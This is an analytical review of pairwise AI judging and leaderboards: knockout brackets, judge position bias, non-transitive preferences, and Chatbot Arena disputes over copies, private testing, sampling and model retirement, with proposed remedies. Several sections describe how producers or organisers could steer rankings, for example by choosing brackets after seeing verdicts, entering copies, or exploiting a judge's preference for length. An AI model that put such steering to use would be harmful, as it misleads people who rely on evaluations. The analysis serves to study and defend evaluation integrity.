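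The table gives the accuracy of the final answers when Guan and Du reran their knockouts under five random brackets. They took multiple-choice items from HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a set of very hard academic questions. In the chess task, the model had to complete a move legally.

| Problems | Writer of the answers | Mean | Lowest of five | Highest of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (150) | GPT-5.2 | 82.68% | 80.67% | 84.00% |
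| AIME (150) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.13% | 97.33% | 99.33% |
| HMMT (93) | GPT-5.2 | 38.06% | 36.56% | 40.86% |
| HMMT (93) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.26% | 53.76% | 58.06% |
| HLE (300) | GPT-5.2 | 15.33% | 14.33% | 16.00% |
| HLE (300) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.80% | 49.00% | 50.33% |
| Legal chess moves (300) | GPT-5.2 | 70.60% | 68.67% | 71.33% |
| Legal chess moves (300) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.27% | 98.00% | 99.00% |

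Guan and Du conclude that the draw matters little compared with the choice of selection method. This is true of most rows, but not of GPT-5.2 on HMMT, where the best and worst of five draws differ by four problems (4.30 percentage points). In the main experiment, the knockout led by only three problems over a method in which the same judges approve or reject each answer separately. With the worst draw, the knockout gets the same score as that method.

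These totals may understate the draw's influence, because a bracket that loses one correct answer can gain another. But random tie-breaking may account for some of the differences.

Guan and Du attribute the small effect to most problems having several correct candidates, so that a poor draw for one does not remove the others. This is plausible for AIME, but it cannot be the main reason for GPT-5.2 on HMMT or HLE, where 57 and 72 percent of problems, respectively, had no correct answer among 16 candidates. The draw had no effect on accuracy on those problems because there was no correct answer to eliminate. That leaves about 40 HMMT problems on which the draw could matter, and the difference of four problems is a tenth of those.

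The accuracy of the judges is another reason. When a correct answer met an incorrect one, the panel's accuracy ranged from 78.4 percent (GPT-5.2 on HLE) to 92.3 percent (Gemini on chess). At the 87.9 percent measured for GPT-5.2 on chess, a single correct answer among seven equally difficult rivals has a 68 percent chance of winning its three matches, wherever it starts in the bracket. In a linear sequence, its chance would range from 41 percent if it entered first to 88 percent if it entered last.

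The panel still missed many correct answers on the hardest questions. With 16 candidates from GPT-5.2, the knockout selected a correct answer on 15.3 percent of the HLE questions. On another 12.7 percent, at least one candidate was correct but the knockout selected a wrong one. Guan and Du found two recurring causes of such failures across their tests: narrow votes for the wrong candidate and early matches between strong candidates.

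### What a deliberately chosen bracket could do

Random brackets measure the effect of luck. They do not show what an organiser could achieve by choosing a bracket after learning the verdicts.

Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and the organiser wants an incorrect one to win. They can put all the correct answers in one half of the draw and the incorrect ones in the other. A correct answer then meets an incorrect one only in the final, where a single mistaken verdict lets the incorrect one win. One random draw in 35 splits the answers this way, so there is an 87 percent chance that none of five random draws will.

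The organiser may also have several mistakes to choose from. Four correct and four incorrect answers form 16 mixed pairs, and a panel that is right 87.9 percent of the time gets about two of them wrong on average. A mistake is useful only if both answers involved can reach the final.

A researcher could use Guan and Du's full set of verdicts on 300 chess problems to count how many of the 315 possible brackets for each problem lead to a correct answer. The counts would show how often an organiser who knew the verdicts could turn a right answer into a wrong one by changing the bracket.

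### Double elimination, Swiss rounds and full comparison

Guan and Du also compared the knockout with formats that give a losing answer another chance. In double elimination, an answer drops out after its second loss. In a Swiss tournament, no answer drops out, and each round pairs answers with similar records. They tried these formats on legal chess moves and on a second chess task, in which a chess program scored each proposed move in pawns.

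| Format | Matches for eight answers | Legal moves, GPT-5.2 | Legal moves, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Move quality, GPT-5.2 | Move quality, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 70.00% | 98.67% | 1.982 | 0.166 |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.33% | 99.00% | 1.905 | 0.194 |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.33% | 98.00% | 1.940 | 0.173 |

Double elimination did best in three of the four comparisons and worst in the other. For legal moves by GPT-5.2, the Swiss result lies within the range of the knockout's results across its five random brackets. These results do little to justify running nearly twice as many matches.

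Playing all 28 matches made more difference. When Guan and Du picked the answer with the most wins, accuracy on GPT-5.2's legal moves rose to 75.67 percent. At least one of the eight answers was correct on 80 percent of these problems, so the knockout chose a wrong answer when a correct one was available on 10 percent of them, and full comparison did so on about 4 percent. Guan and Du emphasise that the knockout captures most of the benefit with a quarter of the matches, but full comparison more than halves these avoidable mistakes.

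### How position bias produces cycles

A judge can rank answers consistently and still produce a cycle if it favours the answer shown first. Suppose it scores answers A, B and C at 3, 2 and 1, but adds 1.5 to the first answer in each pair.

| Pair | Winner if the better answer comes first | Winner if the better answer comes second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B |
| B and C | B | C |
| A and C | A | A |

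If the software shows B before A and C before B, then B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. If it orders each pair at random, this cycle appears a quarter of the time.

Asking about each pair in both orders shows that the verdicts on A against B and on B against C are unreliable. Treating them as ties removes the cycle, but each match in a knockout needs a winner. Guan and Du settle a judge's contradictory verdicts at random, which with a single judge would bring the cycle back a quarter of the time. Asking in both orders still helps, because the bias no longer systematically favors one place in the pair, and the votes of several judges can outweigh a random one.

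Judging each pair in both orders cannot remove a cycle that comes from the content of the answers. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that compares answers on rigour, vividness and richness. Its preferences can form a cycle whichever answer it reads first, like those of the person choosing among three flats in the earlier example.

Guan and Du report how often their judges picked the first answer before any correction.

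| Judge | Writer of the answers | First answer picked, range over five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% to 49% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 32% to 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-8B | 46% to 68% |

GPT-5-mini picked the second of GPT-5.2's answers about twice as often as the first, though the paper calls this preference mild. A judge that chooses the same answer in both orders picks the first position once and the second position once. If GPT-5-mini never abstained and picked the first position 32 percent of the time, it must have given contradictory verdicts on at least 36 percent of pairs. Many of these pairs may have contained two correct answers, in which case the contradiction did not reduce accuracy.

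The direction of the bias also changed with the model whose solutions were being judged. GPT-5-mini favoured the second answer when judging GPT-5.2's solutions to HMMT problems, but picked the first answer 68 percent of the time when judging Qwen3-8B's. Always putting a certain answer first to offset the bias, as Wu and colleagues did with search results, could therefore make the bias worse when the material changes.

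Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for a link between position bias and cycles in AlpacaEval, a set of 805 open-ended instructions. GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, compared three closely matched models' answers to each instruction. The researchers averaged its preferences over both orders of presentation before looking for cycles.

| Effect of order on the three comparisons | Instructions | Instructions with a cycle |
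|---|---|---|
| No preference changed | 217 | 1 |
| At least one preference changed | 588 | 22 |

Nearly all the cycles occurred where order affected a comparison. This does not prove that position bias caused them, since order effects and cycles are both more likely when answers are close in quality. Reducing position bias also does not always reduce cycles. When Xu and colleagues had the judge write out its reasoning first, the number of instructions on which order changed nothing rose from 217 to 301, but the number of cycles also rose, from 23 to 47.

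### Three ways of counting

Published rates of non-transitivity range from below 1 percent to 68 percent, largely because researchers count different things. Cycles are non-transitive, but Xu et al. and Yu et al. also count some patterns with ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Tasks | Judge | Share non-transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
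| Guan and Du | Sets of three answers to the same problem | Mathematics, multiple choice and chess | GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.5% to 10.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | Instructions, for one set of three models at a time | Open-ended instructions | GPT-4-Turbo | 3.98% to 8.45%, or 0.25% to 2.86% without a margin for near-ties |
| Yu and colleagues | Answers that belong to a non-transitive group | Open-ended instructions | Qwen2.5-Max | 67.96% |

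Yu and colleagues compared seven models' answers to each question. They grouped answers together if a path of wins or ties led from each one to every other. They counted a group of three or more as non-transitive unless all its members tied with each other.

One verdict can greatly change this measure. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers consistently on 20 of the 21 pairs, but picks the worst answer over the best. All seven then belong to one group, so the rate is 100 percent, even though only five of the 35 possible sets of three (14 percent) form a cycle.

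The rate can be 100 percent without any cycle. Suppose the judge again ranks the seven answers, but its verdict on each pair of neighbours in the ranking depends on which answer is shown first. Yu and colleagues record such contradictory verdicts as ties. These ties link the best answer to the worst in a chain, so all seven count as non-transitive, although no answer beats a better one.

A judge that tossed a coin would produce a cycle in one quarter of all sets of three, so 75 percent would be transitive by chance. Guan and Du's 89 to 98 percent is much better than that, but the margin is smaller than the raw figures suggest. On Yu and colleagues' measure, random verdicts on seven answers would put 96 percent of them in a non-transitive group, compared with 68 percent for Qwen2.5-Max.

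Eight answers form 56 sets of three. If 5 percent of these are non-transitive, a judge averages nearly three such sets per problem, so a high percentage of transitive sets does not mean that most problems are free of cycles. Guan and Du also measured each judge separately, but the panel's vote decides the match. Even perfectly consistent judges can produce a cycle when they vote together, as in the three-voter example.

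The tasks also differ. A mathematics problem has a correct answer, so a judge that can recognise it has a basis for ranking answers consistently. An open-ended instruction leaves more room for answers with different strengths. Xu and colleagues found the most non-transitive results when all three models were close in quality, and the fewest when the gaps were clear. The figures therefore cannot show whether Qwen2.5-Max is a less consistent judge than GPT-5-mini.

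A low rate of cycles also does not prove that a judge is good. When Xu and colleagues allowed no margin for near-ties, the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on fewer than 2 percent of instructions, but the order of the answers changed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96 percent. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, made its averaged verdicts consistent. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

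Yu and colleagues tried to train a more consistent judge by removing the verdicts responsible for non-transitive groups, about a fifth of the total, from its training data. The share of answers in such groups fell from 64 to 51 percent, but agreement with human judges rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 percent.

### Rankings that depend on a baseline

Developers also use pairwise verdicts to rank whole models. AlpacaEval compares each model with a single baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, and ranks the models by how often the judge prefers their answers. Xu and colleagues tested this method with 20 models, using each in turn as the baseline. Only 20 percent of the models kept the same rank with every baseline, and on average 61 percent of the places matched between any two of the 20 rankings. Many of these changes may be small, because when two neighbouring models swap places, both count as having moved.

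These changes in ranking can occur without a cycle between models. Suppose X beats Y on 55 percent of instructions and Z on 60 percent, while Y beats Z on 65 percent. X beats both other models, but ranking by win rate against Z puts Y first. Xu and colleagues found small differences of this sort. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied when compared directly, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72 percent of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4o won 68 percent.

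When the judge's preferences were averaged over all instructions, and over repeated comparisons in both orders, there was no cycle among the 20 models. A knockout based on these averages would therefore have the same winner under any draw, apart from ties. With one comparison per instruction in a random order, a cycle did appear. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

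This also explains how Guan and Du could find little effect of the draw while Xu and colleagues found that rankings changed with the baseline. A knockout uses only who wins each match, and Guan and Du measured only whether the final answer was correct. A ranking against a baseline depends on the size of each win, and every place in it counts.

Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other to avoid relying on one baseline. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option one strength score and derives its chance of winning any match from the difference in scores. Such scores cannot represent a cycle, but they average each model's results over many opponents. Xu and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers.

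| Ranking method | Pairs of models in a different order from Chatbot Arena, out of 190 | After correcting for answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | 35 | 17 |
| Every model against every other | 30 | 13 |

Based on the correlations that Xu and colleagues report, comparisons with every opponent corrected four or five pairs, while the correction for length fixed 17 or 18. The judge's bias toward long answers was therefore a bigger problem than the choice of baseline, at least for agreement with human voters on this test.

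Full comparison requires many more matches as a leaderboard grows, so Xu and colleagues also tried a method inspired by Swiss tournaments. A new model first meets a random opponent, which gives a rough estimate of its strength. In each later match, it meets the model with the closest score among those it has not yet faced. The method recalculates the scores after every match. Placing a new model among 20 others takes five opponents instead of 20, and the resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from full comparison.

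## Evidence on steering by AI model producers and by those who run the comparisons

Most of the evidence on whether anyone steers AI comparisons comes from public leaderboards, especially Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena), which fits a Bradley–Terry model to all its users' votes and ranks the AI models by score. Leaderboards don't eliminate any models, so findings about them apply to knockouts only where the same cause operates in both.

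A producer can gain from entering copies of an AI model in two ways. First, two copies receive different votes by chance and so get different scores, and the producer can advertise the better one. A second copy gives the producer a similar second chance in a knockout with uncertain verdicts. Second, the added entries change the mix of opponents. A leaderboard score depends on an AI model's results against all the opponents it meets, so adding opponents that suit it can raise its rank. In a knockout, an added opponent can affect the outcome only through the matches it plays and the places it takes in the draw.

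### Copies of a producer's own model

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of luck in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* by assuming that every vote follows the Bradley–Terry model. Under this assumption, the leaderboard's statistics are correct and its only weakness is a limited number of votes.

An extra copy has two effects under this assumption. The extra-chance effect, which they call the "lottery ticket" effect, always helps the producer, because the copy receives its own random set of votes and the producer benefits from the higher of the two scores. The new-competitor effect can help or hurt, because every other model is now also compared with the copy, which shifts all the scores a little.

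Hays and colleagues prove that the new-competitor effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair. They conclude that an extra copy benefits a producer if the original has a real but uncertain chance of coming first on a leaderboard the producer cares about, such as one for models whose parameters anyone can download. The uncertainty matters because, with unlimited votes, the ranking would follow the models' true strengths and a copy would add nothing.

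To estimate the gains, they treated the site's published scores on 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes from them. They then added one to five copies of one model at a time and recorded the rank of the best copy. Some models rose seven or more places with a single copy. The largest gains came in the rankings for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models on average. Gains were much smaller in the main text ranking, where each pair had more votes, and almost disappeared for the very best and very worst models.

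Luck can move a model so far because the scores are close together. Hays and colleagues report that the top-ranked model won 58 percent of its comparisons with the model in 20th place. That is a gap of about 56 points on the site's scale, or about 3 points per place.

The extra-chance effect also applies to knockouts. If all entrants are equally good, a producer's chance of coming first equals their share of the entries, both on the leaderboard and in a balanced bracket decided by coin tosses. The effect may well be larger in knockouts because fewer judgments decide each result. Guan and Du's panel decided a match with ten answers, whereas a leaderboard bases each score on thousands of votes. The effect still requires the verdicts on different copies to vary.

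### Copies of other models

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, study the second cause, the mix of opponents, by comparing Bradley–Terry rankings with the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many others the voters rank below it. When every pair has the same number of votes, ranking models by Bradley–Terry score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate, so a model's rank depends on which opponents are included in the average.

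In this example, voters slightly prefer B to A, but A does better than B against a third model, C.

| | Win rate against the other | Win rate against C | Average with one C | Average with two copies of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 71% | 59.5% | 63.3% |
| B | 52% | 68% | 60.0% | 62.7% |

Entering a second copy of C puts A ahead of B, although no voter has changed their mind. In a knockout, B would win under every order and with any number of copies of C, provided each match had enough votes to make the majority's choice clear. Copying therefore gives no such advantage in a knockout when there is a Condorcet winner and the verdicts are reliable. When the options form a cycle, copies can still change the winner by eliminating a rival.

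The example also does not fit the Bradley–Terry model, under which the stronger of two AI models must have the higher win rate against every common opponent. This is why Hays and colleagues, who assume Bradley–Terry is correct, find only a small new-competitor effect, while Fleisig and colleagues, who use real votes, find a larger one.

Fleisig and colleagues used a public set of about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 55 models. For each model, they looked for the existing competitor whose duplication would help it most, and added up to ten copies of that competitor. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, but most were between one and seven places. Models with several others just above them were the easiest to move.

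These gains may overstate what a producer could achieve. The added copies repeat the original's recorded results, including any lucky ones, whereas a real copy would receive fresh votes. The 55 models form 1,485 pairs with about 67 votes each on average, so a pair's win rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Searching for the most helpful competitor will therefore tend to find one whose recorded results were favourable partly by chance. Fleisig and colleagues did not try the method on a live leaderboard, and they expect that moving a model on one with millions of votes would take more copies.

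They also checked whether the models already on the leaderboard affect each other's ranks in this way. Removing one producer's family of models from the calculation moved some of the remaining models by one to four places relative to each other. Removing the same number of randomly chosen votes reproduced some but not all of these changes. The mix of entrants can therefore affect a ranking even if nobody entered a model for that purpose.

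### Private testing

A producer can also get extra chances by testing several versions in private and publishing only the best score, which avoids filling the leaderboard with copies. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how often this happened on Chatbot Arena, using records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

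They also ran their own small test. They entered two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Many of the paper's writers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. LMArena, which runs the site, also has an interest in the dispute. Its reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, correctly points out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was statistical noise. The gap was 17 points, and each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. But this does not answer the objection, because a producer who publishes the better of two scores benefits from that noise.

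The two sides disagree most about the size of that gain. Singh and colleagues simulated a producer whose versions have an average score of 1,200. Their main text gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, but a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from testing ten. Testing more versions cannot reduce the expected gain, so the two figures cannot describe the same simulation.

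*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to an earlier version of the simulation, objects that the result depends on how much the simulation assumes the model versions differ in quality. If one version is better, the producer gains by choosing it, which is what a leaderboard is supposed to encourage. Only the part of the gain that comes from luck is misleading. LMArena estimates that part at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes.

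A rough calculation supports an estimate of that size. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high on average. Even 11 points would be worth three or four places near the top, given the spacing of 3 points per place that Hays and colleagues' figure implies for early 2026.

LMArena adds that the bias disappears as users vote on the published model. If the new votes are unbiased and count equally with the old ones, another 3,000 would halve the original gain, so the gain is largest when the score first appears.

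A producer who can privately test many answers on a knockout's judge beforehand could enter only the one that did best. A limit on the number of entries would not prevent this, because the producer needs only one. If the knockout's verdicts are independent of the earlier tests, an answer that did best only by luck loses its advantage when the knockout starts, but one that exploits a lasting bias of the judge, such as a preference for length, keeps it.

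### Who decides how often models meet

The organiser of a leaderboard decides which pairs appear and how often. A knockout has no exact equivalent, since each pair meets at most once, but choosing its order can have a similar effect.

Suppose P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each with 60 percent of the votes. If every pair has the same number of votes, all three have the same Bradley–Terry score. The tie disappears if the organiser collects ten times as many votes on one pair as on each of the others.

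| Pair with ten times as many votes | First place |
|---|---|
| P against Q | P |
| Q against R | Q |
| R against P | R |

In each case, the leader is about 30 points ahead of the second-place model. Like a chair who sets the order of a linear sequence, the organiser has not altered any vote. If the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model, uneven sampling does not create this bias, although it makes some scores more precise than others. Xu and colleagues found no cycle among 20 models when they averaged a judge's verdicts over many instructions, so organisers of general leaderboards may have little scope to steer a ranking this way.

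Singh and colleagues found very uneven sampling on Chatbot Arena. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of all comparisons on its busiest day, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3 percent. If 40 models in rotation were sampled equally, each would appear in 5 percent of comparisons. LMArena replies that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users better answers. Neither the figures nor the reply is evidence that anyone chose pairs to change a ranking.

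Frequent comparisons also benefit producers more directly by giving them data, since those who serve their own models can see the questions users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google together received about 40 percent of the data. LMArena objects that the paper undercounts open models, and puts their share at 40.9 percent. The disagreement is largely about which models to call open. Singh and colleagues give 8.9 percent for fully open-source models and 29.7 percent for models that publish only their parameters, a total of 38.6 percent.

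To test whether training on Chatbot Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small language model with different shares of that data. They compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions from the site.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
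| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The improvement was large but specific to questions like those on the site. LMArena objects that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the test does not measure gains on the leaderboard itself. Singh and colleagues cite a very high correlation between ArenaHard and leaderboard rankings, but it comes from models in general and may not hold for models that producers have tuned to the test.

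The organiser also decides when to retire a model. Singh and colleagues count 205 of the 243 models as effectively retired, although the site's published code listed only 47. These included about 88 percent of the models with published parameters and 80 percent of the proprietary ones.

A simulation showed how retiring a model can change the ranking of the others. Four models, A to D, competed on two kinds of task, with most early votes on the first kind and most later votes on the second. Ignoring ties, D had a 10 percent chance of beating B on the first kind and an 80 percent chance on the second. When D was retired halfway through, B and C rose and A fell, and the final ranking differed completely from the one with all four models present throughout.

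A knockout is more vulnerable to steering than a leaderboard when the judge's questions or criteria change between rounds, because a model that loses early never has the chance to do well on the later ones.

### When one system writes, pairs and judges

Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents built on the Gemini models, acts as producer, organiser and judge. It writes, debates and revises scientific hypotheses. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its "idea tournament", which ranks the hypotheses by Elo rating while the system keeps adding new information. A hypothesis that loses a match loses rating points but stays in the tournament, so the tournament is not a knockout.

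The original 2025 design favours pairing hypotheses that resemble each other and gives scheduling priority to new hypotheses and those already near the top. This saves effort on weak ideas, but it also lets early results influence how many further matches a hypothesis gets.

Elo ratings can also depend on the order of the matches, because the system updates them after each one. Suppose three hypotheses, A, B and C, start at 1,200 points, and the standard formula moves up to 32 points per match. If A beats B, then B beats C, and then C beats A, each has one win and one loss, but A finishes with 1,198.5 points, B with 1,200.7 and C with 1,200.8. The effect is small here, and further matches would usually make it less important. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same three results would give all three hypotheses the same score, whatever the order.

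In the 2025 evaluation, higher-rated responses to science questions with known answers were more often correct. Researchers also tested some hypotheses in the laboratory. Nature Asia (2026) reports that Nature published papers on this system and a similar one in May 2026, and describes real-world demonstrations by both teams. Such tests can show that the selected ideas are useful. To measure the effect of the pairing rule, researchers would have to rank the same hypotheses again under different schedules and check whether the same ones ranked highest.

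*EvoSci* (2026) is a second case in which the developers of a system for generating research ideas also ran the comparisons used to evaluate the ideas. They ran the comparisons over five rounds and added up the scores, so one unlucky pairing hurts an idea less than it would in a knockout. As with Co-Scientist, doing both jobs gave the developers an opportunity to steer the results, but it is not evidence that anyone did so.

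No published study appears to cover an AI knockout in which someone with a stake in the result chose the pairings. The closest evidence comes from Guan and Du's random brackets and concerns only luck in the draw. It is unknown how often anyone has both a motive to choose a favourable bracket and enough knowledge of the verdicts to do so.

### Remedies and what they cost

Singh and colleagues propose five rules for leaderboards. The organiser would publish every private score, limit private versions (to three at a time, for example), retire equal shares of open and proprietary models, sample the most uncertain pairs first, and list every model removed from the leaderboard. Publishing every score would stop producers from hiding unlucky results, but it would reveal how unfinished models perform, which could discourage useful testing.

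LMArena accepted part of this. It promised to mark retired models and to state that every provider may test several versions. It also said that if a producer tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the published score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. These measures warn readers about the bias but don't prevent it. A stricter solution is to discard the private votes and calculate the public score from fresh ones. Hays and colleagues note that producers then cannot gain from lucky private results. This method requires more votes from users.

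#### Producers rank their own models

To deal with copies on the public leaderboard, Hays and colleagues propose that each producer rank its own models in advance. If a model then scores higher than one its producer ranked above it, the site lowers its score to match. Suppose a producer enters two identical copies and ranks the first above the second. If the first scores 1,052 and the second 1,069, both end up with 1,052. If the first scores 1,069 and the second 1,052, both keep their scores. The producer's best score is always the first copy's, so the second copy provides no extra chance of a high score.

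They state that under this rule, a producer can gain at most an amount of order 1/√*s* by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once, where *s* is the number of votes per pair. Quadrupling the votes would halve such a limit. However, the lemma behind the result also contains a term of order 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of models, so on a small leaderboard, collecting more votes does not by itself bring the proven limit to zero. The constants are unspecified, so the theorem gives no limit in places or points for a real leaderboard.

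In their simulations, the gains from copying averaged around zero, although a few models still rose by up to about two places. The final rankings were also more accurate than before, even when producers made moderate mistakes in ranking their own models.

A producer may do better under this rule by ranking its own models falsely. Suppose its best model is proprietary and has no chance of coming first overall, but a slightly weaker open model could lead the ranking of open models. If the producer truthfully ranks the proprietary model higher, an unlucky score for that model would also pull down the open one. Applying the rule separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, but the same two models could then appear in a different order on different leaderboards. Hays and colleagues also do not settle how to handle producers who add models over time, after seeing how their earlier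 ones did.

Self-ranking may do little against copies of other producers' models. The site adjusts the scores only after fitting them to all the votes, so an added copy still changes the mix of opponents. The proof limits this effect by assuming that votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the gains in Fleisig and colleagues' data arise partly because the votes there do not follow it.

For a knockout, a simple equivalent would be to let each producer name only one entry before the first match. This would remove the extra chances, but engineers who generate eight answers with one model in order to have eight chances would not want such a rule.

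#### Changing how votes count

Fleisig and colleagues propose giving more weight to wins by models that do well overall. In their data, the largest gain from entering copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places. The weighting also changes the ranking when nobody has entered copies.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, by Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues, replaces the single score with a maximal lottery. This gives each option a probability of being picked, chosen so that no option beats the lottery on average. A Condorcet winner gets all of the probability, while in a cycle several options share it. If A beats B with 60 percent of the votes, B beats C with 70 percent, and C beats A with 70 percent, the lottery picks A and B with probability 40 percent each and C with probability 20 percent. Against A, the lottery wins 0.4 ×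 50 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 50 percent of the time, counting A against itself as an even match.

An exact copy of C would split C's 20 percent chance with it and leave the chances of A and B unchanged. In a random knockout, a copy of C can raise B's chance and lower A's. But the guarantee that A and B are unaffected covers only copies with identical results against every opponent. When each copy receives its own limited set of votes, one may do better by luck, so entering several copies can still give extra chances of a good result.

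The method identifies a group of leading models but does not rank the rest. Its result can change sharply with the mix of voters. On votes from LMArena, the ordinary maximal lottery gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a 100 percent probability. Khalaf and colleagues also calculated a "robust" lottery, which protects the language group it serves worst. It gave the same model 36.3 percent and divided the rest among three others. Someone must choose which groups a robust lottery protects. In their tests, such lotteries improved results for the worst-served groups and modestly reduced them for the best-served ones.

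A maximal lottery also needs information about every pair, so it lacks the knockout's advantage of needing fewer matches. An organiser can influence the result by leaving out some pairs, because the method treats a pair with no votes as a tie. In the example above, if nobody compares C with A, B's probability falls from 40 percent to zero and A's rises to at least two thirds.
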